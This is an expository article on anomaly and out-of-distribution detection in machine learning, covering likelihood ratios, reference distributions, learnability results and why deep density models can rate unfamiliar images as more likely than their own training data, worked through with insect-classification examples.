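# Anomaly detection and the space around the data: why a detector needs a model of more than its training distribution

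## What an anomaly detector must decide, and the argument for modelling more than the data

Anomaly detection means picking out data points that come from a different process than the normal ones, such as a fraudulent payment among honest ones, a reading from a broken sensor, or a chest X-ray showing a disease too new to appear in the training images. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that seem to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They object that this definition doesn't specify how to measure the deviation or how much of it counts as marked.

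Both gaps matter more now that the detector is usually a model that is fitted to normal examples and then used on inputs that may resemble nothing in its training set. Fitting a model to normal examples may not be enough to handle such inputs. Some researchers think it must also model the inputs around those examples.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has illustrated the problem for years with stream insects. Ecologists judge the health of a stream by counting its insects, because the mix of species reveals which pollutants have been in the water. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a project in which entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or similar groupings), and an image classifier trained on photographs of them named the right taxon about 90% of the time. But there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insects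 worldwide, some 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier assigns one of its 54 taxa to everything in the net. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use it without first dealing with the unknown species.

### Outliers, novel classes and out-of-distribution inputs

An anomaly is an input with a different cause from the normal data, while an outlier is a point that lies far from most of the data. Detectors look for outliers because they can measure a point's position but not its cause. Anomalies and outliers usually coincide, but not always. A mayfly of an unknown species that looks just like a known one is an anomaly but not an outlier. A mayfly of a known species on an odd background may be an outlier that no ecologist cares about. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*,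 calls this "nuisance novelty".

New classes often stand out when a person has picked good measurements. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, plot Ronald Fisher's iris data by sepal length and petal length. If the training set held only the species versicolor and virginica, a setosa would be an obvious outlier, since its petals are much shorter. Petal length was in the data because somebody had thought it worth measuring, and nobody makes that choice for the features inside a deep network.

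An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any distribution other than that of the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls the change semantic shift when the input belongs to a novel class and covariate shift when the images are collected in a new way. For the insects, a new species under the same laboratory camera is a semantic shift, and a known species photographed on a riverbank is a covariate shift.

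Some authors use "OOD" only for tests that mix two data sets, and Dietterich's 2021 lecture contrasts these with novel-class tests. An example of the first is training on handwritten digits and then mixing in pictures of clothing; an example of the second is training on the digits 1 to 5 and then testing on all ten. He considers the clothing test easier, because separate data sets differ in their overall image statistics, and less useful, because a postcode reader is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt.

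### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Suppose four insects of known species score 1, 2, 4 and 7, and four of unknown species score 3, 5, 8 and 9. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector wrongly flags the known insect that scored 7 and misses the unknown one that scored 3. Both error rates are then 25%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches every unknown insect but flags half the known ones, while raising it to 7.5 flags no known insects but misses half the unknown ones.

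AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Four unknown and four known insects make 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The unknown insect with score 3 outscores two known ones, the one with score 5 outscores three, and the ones with scores 8 and 9 outscore all four. That makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

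AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Dietterich cites a simple estimate from 2011 that put the equal error rate for the 54-taxon insect classifier at 20%. If 50 of 1,000 insects are unknown, a detector with that error rate flags 40 of them and 190 of the 950 known insects, so more than four-fifths of its flags are false alarms.

Choosing the threshold already takes some knowledge of the anomalies. To hold false alarms at 5%, one needs only the scores of known insects. To catch 95% of the unknown ones, one needs the distribution of their scores, and there are no labelled examples to estimate it from. Dietterich's lecture describes a way round this that uses an unlabelled field sample. Let F₀, Fₘ and Fₐ be the shares of known, field-sample and unknown insects that score below a given threshold, and let α be the share of unknown insects in the field sample. Then

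Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α.

If α is 0.2, and 95% of known insects but only 82% of the field sample score below the threshold, then Fₐ = (0.82 − 0.8 × 0.95)/0.2 = 0.3, so the detector misses 30% of the unknown insects. This calculation requires α, which the data don't determine in general, though one can estimate a lower bound for it under some assumptions.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Open-Insect, an insect recognition benchmark. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, Open-Insect includes a test set of species that science has probably not described yet. A baseline trained only on known species has an AUROC of 0.929 on local unknown species, 0.947 on non-local ones and 0.967 on insects that aren't moths. Adding images of other species to the training and lowering the classifier's confidence on them raises the figure for local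 species to 0.949, and the full method reaches 0.958. These self-reported results support training on outside examples, but they also show how well a classifier can do without them.

### Encoder, feature space and logits

Most such detectors start from a classifier. Its encoder E turns an image x into a vector of features z = E(x), called the image's representation, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. In the network that Dietterich describes, z has 1,024 numbers. For each class k, the classifier computes a raw score called the logit, ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ, which is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

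A classifier's softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is assigned to "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. One common anomaly score, one minus the highest probability, therefore can't distinguish these two cases, but another, the highest logit with its sign reversed, can.

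### The argument

The case for modelling more than the data has three premises and a conclusion that also serves as a premise for the remedies:

1. Where there are no training data, an assumption fixes the score; the data do not.
2. Deep density models fitted only to the data often make that assumption badly.
3. A detector can use only what its representation keeps, and training on the data alone does not reward keeping what only anomalies show.
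4. So the modelling or the training must bring in the region around the data.

The first premise is close to a mathematical fact. A density is probability per unit of volume, here over the input space, the set of all images the camera could produce. The usual method fits a density model P by maximizing the average of log P(x) over the training points, then uses −log P(x) as the anomaly score. We can move a thousandth of the probability into any patch of input space that contains no data, which gives a new model 0.999P + 0.001U, where U is uniform on the patch. The log density at every training point falls by only about 0.001. Inside the patch, the density is now at least 0.001 divided by the patch's volume, which for a small enough patch is higher than the density at the data. The two models therefore fit the training data almost equally well, but the new one scores points in the patch as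 less anomalous than the training data, even if P scores them as highly anomalous.

Nobody would choose the second model on purpose, because people assume that densities are smooth. How smooth they assume a density to be can change which point is more anomalous. Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on each training point and adds the bumps up, and the analyst has to choose their width h. Suppose 99 training insects are at one point and one is far away. Query A is 2 units from the isolated insect, and query B is 3 units from the group. Leaving out a common factor, the density is e^(−4/(2h²)) at A and 99e^(−9/(2h²)) at B. With h = 1 these are 0.14 and 1.1, so A is more anomalous. With h = 0.5 they are about 0.0003 and 0.0000015, so B is more anomalous.

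Choosing the width with held-out data makes it less arbitrary. But the held-out points come from the same regions as the training data, so using the same width in the gaps is still an assumption. Scores based on the distance to the nearest training example avoid densities, but they move the assumption into the choice of distance.

Despite these problems, the usual assumptions work reasonably well with hand-made features. In a benchmarking study that Dietterich reports, covering 11,888 test sets built from 19 public ones, the best methods were nearest-neighbour distance and isolation forests, which measure how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest.

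The second premise is that this works less well with images. Salehi and colleagues note that autoregressive models, density models that build up an image one piece at a time, can assign higher likelihood to abnormal images than to normal ones. In his March 2021 seminar *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich gives the example of methods that have difficulty recognising photographs of house numbers as anomalies when the normal data are celebrity faces. This premise is empirical, so better models could in principle overturn it.

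The third premise has two parts, and only the first is certain. If the encoder maps a known insect x and an unknown insect x′ to the same z, no score computed from z can separate them. The second part concerns what the network learns in training. Suppose an unknown species has a red stripe that none of the 54 taxa has. A feature that responds only to red stripes is zero on every training image, so it adds nothing to any logit and leaves the training loss unchanged, and training does not push the network to learn it. Training on a single normal class can fail more drastically. Deep SVDD, a method that trains an encoder to place normal inputs near a fixed centre, can satisfy its objective by placing every input there, and Salehi and colleagues report that this happens when training runs too long.

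Still, failing to reward a model for keeping a feature does not penalize it for doing so. Dietterich (2021), in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, writes that scores taken from a classifier "should not work", because the classifier should discard everything irrelevant to its classes, but that they work fairly well. He and Guyer later proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain this, which is that such scores detect the absence of familiar features. The third premise does not apply to models that can reconstruct their input exactly, though the second still applies to those that are density models.

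The first premise shows that something besides the data has to determine the score in empty regions. That could be more data, but a good distance measure or a well-chosen architecture might be enough. The conclusion therefore follows only if "bring in" is broad enough to include choosing a measure or an architecture.

Versions of the argument date back to at least 1994, when Christopher Bishop proposed that a detector compare the density of the data with a second distribution. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) studied open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. They found that putting a threshold on softmax probabilities helped somewhat, but argued that nothing in the theory or practice of deep networks met the formal definition of the task.

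Dietterich made the argument about representations most clearly in his seminar. A classifier learns a representation z to separate its classes, loses information in the process, and often maps outliers close to the known classes. He proposed adding simulated anomalies to the training so that z "can represent 'open space'", in the hope that the network would generalise from them. He said that this had no theoretical guarantee and that he had not yet tried it. By 2024 he was recommending that developers train on all the data they can find, including altered and synthetic images, so that the network has features even for new objects.

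### Three ways to cover the surrounding region

The surrounding region is the part of the input space near the training data that contains little or none of that data. Covering it can mean using a reference distribution, a second distribution that represents everything else. In the simplest form, shown in Dietterich's seminar, the modeller draws random points uniformly from a box around the data and trains a classifier to tell them from the real points. The classifier's output is the anomaly score. The random points needn't look like real anomalies, but by using them the modeller specifies an alternative to the data distribution everywhere in the box.

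It can also mean keeping outside inputs distinct in feature space, which is what "open space" refers to. An unknown insect then maps to a region with no known insects.

It can also mean controlling the output far from the data. A logit is a weighted sum, so making z ten times as long in the same direction makes every logit ten times as large, and a score based on the highest logit then rates the input as extremely familiar. Dietterich lists checks against this general kind of bad behaviour under the name "distribution-independent machine learning". One example is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves.

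A detector can have one of these properties and lack the others. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies any upper bound on that constant but can't detect anomalies. A reference distribution over the feature space can't distinguish two insects that the encoder maps to the same point. An encoder may keep unknown insects well apart from known ones but place them far out in a direction where some logit is large and the classifier is most confident.

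## Why a density has to be compared with something

If an ecologist knew exactly how the known and unknown insects in a stream were distributed, the best anomaly score would be the ratio of their two densities. A detector that uses only the density of the known insects has to assume a density for the unknown ones, and the usual assumption is so simple that it is easy to overlook.

### The best score for two known distributions

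Suppose a camera records only an insect's colour, and the colours have these shares:

| Colour | Share of known insects | Share of unknown insects | Unknown ÷ known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Green | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Black | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Yellow | 5% | 20% | 4 |

The ecologist will accept false alarms on 10% of the known insects. Flagging black insects uses all of this allowance and catches 60% of the unknown insects. Yellow is the rarest colour among the known insects, but flagging it uses half the allowance and catches only 20% of the unknown insects, and the remaining half is too small to flag black insects as well. The last column gives the percentage of unknown insects caught per percentage point of false alarms, so the ecologist should flag the colours with the highest ratios first.

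Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, LR(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_in is the density of the normal inputs and p_out is the density of the anomalies. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other score does better. To see why, let R be the region where the ratio exceeds some threshold t, and let A be any other region that causes no more false alarms than R. The part that R and A share contributes equally to both, so we can ignore it. In the part of R outside A, p_out is more than t times p_in. In the part of A outside R, it is at most t times p_in. If P_in and P_out are the probabilities of whole regions, then

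P_out(R outside A) ≥ t × P_in(R outside A) ≥ t × P_in(A outside R) ≥ P_out(A outside R).

The middle step holds because A causes no more false alarms than R. So R catches at least as many anomalies as A.

The likelihood ratio therefore catches the most anomalies at every false-alarm rate, which also gives it the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out. They reach the same score from Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs are anomalies, the probability that x is one of them is

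α × LR(x) / (α × LR(x) + 1 − α).

If 5% of insects are unknown, a black insect has a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.95) = 24% probability of being unknown. A larger share α of unknown insects raises this probability for every colour but doesn't change how the colours rank. The share of anomalies therefore affects where to put the threshold, but not which score to use.

### What a threshold on the density assumes

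Nobody has the column of shares for undescribed species. Christopher Bishop had a similar problem in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He wanted to know how far to trust a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines when its input differed from its training data. According to Zhang and Wischik, he suggested making p_out constant.

For the insects, this means giving each colour a 25% share of the unknown species. The ratios for brown, green, black and yellow are then 0.42, 1, 2.5 and 5, which ranks the colours from most common to rarest among known insects. With any data, if p_out is a constant c, the ratio c/p_in(x) rises exactly when p_in(x) falls, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on p_in(x). A detector that flags inputs with low density is therefore a likelihood ratio test against a uniform reference distribution, even if its designer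 didn't intend one. The designer has also assumed some boundary, since a constant density over an infinite space can't have a total probability of 1.

*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) points out that thresholding the density is optimal if the novelties are uniform, but can do arbitrarily badly if they are far from uniform and overlap with the normal data.

Zhang and Wischik give a one-dimensional example. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a faulty sensor gets stuck near the average, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The faulty readings lie where normal readings are densest, so scoring readings by low density gives an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio is highest near zero, so it ranks the readings in the opposite order and has an AUROC of about 0.94. The density model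 is already exact, so a better fit wouldn't help. Zhang and Wischik still consider low density a reasonable sign of an outlier, but the stuck sensor's readings are anomalies that aren't outliers.

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines anomalies relative to a known reference distribution μ. The density of the data relative to μ is h(x), so h(x) = 3 means that the data are three times as concentrated around x as the reference is. An input is an anomaly if h(x) is at most a threshold ρ. With a uniform μ and ρ = 0.5, the black and yellow insects are anomalies, because their values of h are 0.4 and 0.2. If the data and threshold stay the same but μ gives black 10% and every other colour 30%, h rises to 1 for black and only the yellow insects are still anomalies.

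Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform. This choice is sometimes reasonable. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks inputs in much the same way as a nearest-neighbour density estimate, and Dietterich reports that it does well on hand-made features. Good hand-made features tend to put anomalies in the empty parts of the space.

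An unlabelled field sample can replace the guess. If a share α of the sample consists of unknown insects, its density is (1 − α)p_in(x) + αp_out(x), and dividing this by p_in(x) gives

(1 − α) + α × LR(x).

This score rises with the likelihood ratio, so it ranks the insects in the same order, even though nobody has identified any unknown insects. With α = 0.2, the field sample is 50% brown, 22% green, 20% black and 8% yellow. Dividing these figures by the shares among known insects gives 0.83, 0.88, 2 and 1.6, so black comes first, as it should. Scott and Blanchard therefore recommend training a classifier to tell the normal examples from the unlabelled ones. Their method uses the field sample to compute the score, whereas Dietterich's formula, described earlier, used one to choose the threshold.

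The method gets harder as anomalies get rarer. Under Scott and Blanchard's bound, the classifier's shortfall from the best possible performance can be 1/α times as large on the anomalies as on the field sample, or 100 times as large if 1% of the insects are unknown. If the field sample contains no anomalies, the classifier has to separate two samples from the same distribution, and its output could be anything. Scott and Blanchard therefore add a few uniformly distributed points to the field sample. Any real novelties outnumber these points, and if there are none, the method falls back on the uniform reference. Even so, the ratio only reflects the kinds of novelty in the sample, so it doesn't account for a species that first reaches the stream next year.

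Zhang and Wischik show that many other detectors are likelihood ratio tests with some stand-in for p_out. These include methods that use real outliers, several corrections to image models, and a score that uses only a classifier's predicted probabilities. That score, the entropy H of those probabilities, is zero if the classifier is certain of one class and highest if it gives all classes the same probability. The matching reference density is proportional to e^H × p_in(x). For the 54-taxon insect classifier, e^H lies between 1 and 54.

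That reference has almost no probability where the known insects have almost none, so it's an odd model of insects from outside the training data. We can also rewrite nearly any score S as a likelihood ratio this way, by taking the reference to be proportional to e^S × p_in(x), so doing this is no evidence that the score is good. The rewriting is useful because it makes the implied reference explicit, and we can then judge whether anomalies could plausibly look like that.

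### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

A uniform reference isn't a neutral choice, even for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates usually isn't uniform in another.

Suppose the gap x, in seconds, between two insects passing a counter has an exponential distribution with density e^(−x). At x = 0.01 the density is 0.99, and at x = 1 it is 0.37, so the longer gap is more anomalous. If we record the same gaps on a logarithmic scale, as z = log x, a short interval around x = 0.01 becomes 100 times as wide but contains the same probability, so the density there falls to 0.0099. Around x = 1 the width doesn't change, and the density is still 0.37. The shorter gap is now more anomalous, although only the scale has changed.

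If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density at f(x) equals the density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this formula to argue that even a perfect density model isn't enough. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, a detector's result for an object should not depend on which invertible description of the object it receives. For example, a photograph of a mayfly shows the same mayfly after any reversible change of file format. Density scores violate this principle, although a classifier with enough data can satisfy it, since the labels stay attached to the objects.

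Three constructions show how badly they violate it. One makes the density constant. The change of variable u = 1 − e^(−x) spreads the exponential gaps evenly between 0 and 1, so every gap has density 1 and the score can't rank them. A similar change works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time, if the density is positive throughout a convex region.

Another construction can produce any desired ranking. Le Lan and Dinh start with a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and stretch the last coordinate at the rate p(x)/s(x). Stretching divides the density p(x) by this rate, so the density in the new coordinates is s(x).

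In two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. It maps a small neighbourhood containing both points to a patch of uniform density. It then rotates the inside of the patch until the points have changed places, with the rotation fading to zero at the edge, and maps everything back. So knowing that a set of features follows a standard Gaussian distribution doesn't show which inputs have low density.

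Le Lan and Dinh agree that inputs are rarely designed to mislead a detector, and ordinary coordinates may carry useful knowledge, as petal length does for irises. But they point out that manufacturers tune image sensors for other purposes and that software adjusts and shrinks images before a detector receives them. Their constructions show that a detector's success depends on an assumption about the coordinates that more data can't supply. They don't show that densities over ordinary pixels will fail.

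An image of 15,625 pixels, most of them various shades of black, illustrates the problem. White pixels are rare, but they are all nearly the same colour, so their density equals that of the black ones, about 0.001. A particular dark grey has density 0.0001. People looking at the image would pick out the white pixels, but a density score ranks the grey ones as more anomalous. The density score isn't obviously wrong, since the grey pixels are about ten times as rare as the white ones. People notice how far white is from black, which the density doesn't measure.

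A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor at each point. If the reference for the gaps is uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, its density is 0.1, and the ratio of data to reference is 9.9 at x = 0.01 and 3.7 at x = 1. On the logarithmic scale, the reference has densities of 0.001 and 0.1 at those points, and the ratios are still 0.0099/0.001 = 9.9 and 0.37/0.1 = 3.7.

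But the modeller still has to choose the reference. Spreading it evenly over seconds puts 100 times as much probability between 1 and 10 seconds as between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm gives the two ranges equal probability. The first reference is sensible if the modeller is worried that insects have stopped coming, because it makes long gaps more suspicious. The second is better for finding the tiny gaps that appear when the counter counts one insect twice. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, and they see that explicitness as an advantage.

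This argument is about continuous inputs. Discrete inputs, such as words or categories, each have a probability that doesn't depend on any measure of volume, but it does depend on how we choose to divide the world into categories. Merging two species into one category adds their probabilities, so the merged category looks more normal than either species did.

### Learning the ratio with a classifier

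The classifier from Dietterich's seminar, which tells data points from reference points, estimates the ratio without anyone fitting a density first. With equal numbers of both, let g(x) be its output, the probability that x came from the reference. The usual training loss at x is, on average, proportional to

−p(x) log(1 − g) − u(x) log g,

where p is the density of the data and u is the density of the reference. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to g is zero. That requires p/(1 − g) = u/g, so

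g(x) = u(x) / (p(x) + u(x)).

For a given x, the best output g(x) depends only on the ratio p(x)/u(x). Since the modeller knows u, they can calculate the density as p(x) = u(x)(1 − g(x))/g(x).

Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the reference is uniform from −5 to 5, with density 0.1. At x = 0 the data density is 0.399, so g = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.399) = 0.20. At x = 2 the data density is 0.054 and g is 0.65, and at x = 3 the data density is 0.0044 and g is 0.96. g passes 0.5 at about x = ±1.66. A detector that flags everything beyond these points also flags about 10% of the normal data.

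Dietterich calls the method noise-contrastive estimation, after 2010 work by Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen, but notes that a standard statistics textbook describes the basic idea as "well known statistical folklore". Steinwart and colleagues had proved the idea in 2005, showing that when the data has weight s and the reference has weight 1 − s, the classifier's boundary is the line h(x) = ρ, where ρ = (1 − s)/s. With equal weights, ρ is 1, which is why the boundary above lies where the density of the data equals 0.1. Giving the reference less weight moves the boundary outwards and reduces false alarms.

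Their proof also provides a way to compare detectors without any anomalies. For a chosen reference and threshold, the classification error is

(share of data flagged + ρ × share of reference accepted) / (1 + ρ).

We can estimate both shares from test data and reference points. In the example, a detector that flags everything beyond ±1.66 flags 9.6% of the data and accepts 33% of the reference, for an error of 0.21. A second detector with cut-offs at ±3 flags only 0.3% of the data but accepts 60% of the reference, which raises the error to 0.30. The second detector is worse at finding points spread evenly between −5 and 5. Whether it's worse at finding real anomalies depends on how much they resemble such points.

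The classifier's training set has no data or reference points outside the box. Its output at x = 20 therefore depends on how that type of classifier extends its boundary, which is the same kind of assumption the reference was supposed to replace. A larger box moves the edge further away but leaves fewer reference points near the data.

### Why uniform background points fail in many dimensions

It's easy to fill the space around the data with background points in one dimension, but practically impossible in many. Suppose the normal data lie inside a ball, and the modeller draws background points uniformly from the smallest cube that contains it. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of its square. It fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions, 0.25% in 10, and about 0.0000025% in 20. The rest of the volume is in the corners. Of a million background points, about 2,500 fall inside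 the ball in 10 dimensions. In 20 dimensions the expected number is 0.025, so there will usually be none.

The classifier then has no information about where the data end. Suppose that in 20 dimensions all the normal data lie within half the ball's radius. A classifier that accepts the entire ball accepts about a million times as much volume as it should (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), yet it will usually make no mistake on a million background points. A classifier with a tight boundary does no better on the training set, so which of the two results from training depends on the network and the optimiser. The formula for g(x) is still correct, but it describes the best possible classifier, and a million points are far too few to find it.

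The difficulty is far greater for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and drawing each at random produces static. A network can separate static from photographs of insects by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, without learning anything about insects. It will then rate an unknown mayfly as normal, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a mayfly are just as similar.

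A classifier learns more from a reference closer to the data, because the two are harder to tell apart. If the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, they lie about 4.4 units from the centre on average. A Gaussian reference with standard deviation 1.5 lies about 6.6 units out, and the two overlap enough for the classifier to learn where the data thin out. But this reference only represents anomalies that are more spread out than the data. The ratio of data density to reference density is highest at the centre, so the detector would accept a stuck sensor whose readings always lie there. Examples of real outliers can serve as the reference instead, but the detector then depends on how closely the anomalies it encounters in use resemble those examples.

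### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

The arguments so far concern particular scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from normal training data without assumptions about those inputs. The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of detection rules. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best rule in the set as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of normal and OOD distributions.

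If every pair is permitted, detection isn't learnable with any set of rules that leaves the algorithm a real choice. Pairs that overlap cause the problem. In the colour example, black insects occur among both the known and the unknown species. If 1% of all insects are unknown, a black insect has a 94% chance of being known, and the best rule accepts it. If half are unknown, it has an 86% chance of being unknown, and the best rule flags it. The training set contains only known insects and looks the same in both cases, so the algorithm chooses the same rule for both and is wrong in at least one.

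AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown insects, but Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for it. The best order of the colours depends on the colours of the unknown species. If most of them are black, for example, black should come first. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related proof from the same period that no test can do better than chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

Detection can be unlearnable even when no input could be both normal and OOD. The flexibility of a set of rules can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fang and colleagues show that it doesn't do so for OOD detection, even without overlap, if some rule in the set accepts infinitely many inputs and every input is flagged by at least one rule. With a finite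 input space and a single normal class, detection can be learnable, but under mild conditions this requires a set that contains almost every possible rule.

A finite input space helps little in practice. An algorithm could memorise the training data, accept the inputs it has seen and flag everything else. If normal and OOD inputs never coincide, it never misses an anomaly, but its false alarms disappear only once it has seen practically every normal input. The space of 32 by 32 pixel images with 256 levels per colour is finite, but it contains about 10^7398 images.

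Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection succeeds. If there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each normal distribution, a single rule must come close to both the fewest possible false alarms and the fewest possible misses, whichever permitted OOD distribution turns up. They conclude that we shouldn't expect any detection algorithm to work universally.

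These theorems are about the worst case, so they don't contradict the good benchmark results that many detectors achieve. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to close this gap by relaxing the definition. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one can fix a sufficient number of training examples in advance, from non-uniform learnability, where the number is finite but may depend on the distribution that the data come from. Their results for continuous inputs are as follows:

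| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal and OOD regions don't overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal or the OOD density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
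| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

The first row gives an even stronger negative result than the earlier work. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and the same sample could come from a distribution that puts normal data in those gaps or from one that puts anomalies there. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. If 20% of inputs are anomalies, this bound is 16%, compared with an error of 20% for a detector that never flags anything.

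If a gap separates the normal and anomalous regions, so that every anomaly is more than a distance τ from every possible normal input, a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set to τ can't miss an anomaly. It accepts only inputs within τ of a training example, and its false alarms disappear as the training set grows.

Limits on how quickly a density can change work in a similar way. If the density of the anomalies is zero throughout the normal region and can't rise quickly, few anomalies can lie close to any training example, so a detector that accepts a small enough ball around each example will miss few of them. If the limit applies to the normal density instead, the detector estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is high enough. Thresholding a density has a guarantee under these conditions, even though the density isn't the best possible score.

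Assuming convexity lets a detector accept everything between its training examples, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution. Suppose 99% of the normal data lie exactly on a circle and the other 1% lie inside it. The polygon spanned by any finite sample touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses nearly all the data on the circle. Requiring the data to have a density rules out this case, because a curve has no area and so can't hold 99% of the probability. But the data may still crowd into a very thin band along the edge, and the thinner the band, the more examples the detector needs.

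Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether any benchmark does. Their algorithms also take the size of the gap or the limit on the density as given, and a sample of normal data can't show how far away the nearest anomaly is. So the first premise, that something other than the data has to determine the score in empty regions, still holds. But that something needn't be a reference distribution, since a lower bound on the gap requires no assumption about what the anomalies look like or how they are distributed.

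Such a bound can still require an enormous number of examples. Suppose the normal data fill a cube with sides 1 unit long, and every anomaly is more than 0.5 units away from it. A ball of radius 0.5 around a training example covers at most 0.25% of the cube in 10 dimensions, so the detector needs at least 400 examples to cover the cube. In 20 dimensions it needs at least 40 million. Photographs of insects don't fill a cube, and if they vary in only a few ways, far fewer examples may be enough.

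## Why deep density models rate some unfamiliar images as more likely than their own data

By 2018, density models could generate convincing images, and many researchers expected them to give unfamiliar images a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that a model trained on one set of photographs can give a higher density to a completely different set than to its own. This is the main evidence for the second premise, that deep density models fitted only to the data often handle the space around it badly. Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in how people use them.

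### Photographs and house numbers

Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. This kind of model is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, and training pushes these lists towards a standard Gaussian distribution. By the earlier formula for a change of coordinates, the density of an image satisfies

log p(x) = log p(z) + log(factor by which f stretches volume around x).

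Researchers call the density that a model gives to an input its likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They then computed the model's likelihood for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and for house numbers from SVHN, which is drawn from Google Street View images. They did the same with greyscale images, training on FashionMNIST (clothing) and testing on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

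| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2^3300 times the density of a typical photograph from its own data set.

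When a Glow model is trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the whole distribution of likelihoods is higher for SVHN house numbers, so a few odd images can't explain the result. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, gave the same result, and so did a variational autoencoder, which generates images from hidden variables. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping the training early wouldn't help either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. And although the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers higher likelihoods, it never generates anything that looks like one.

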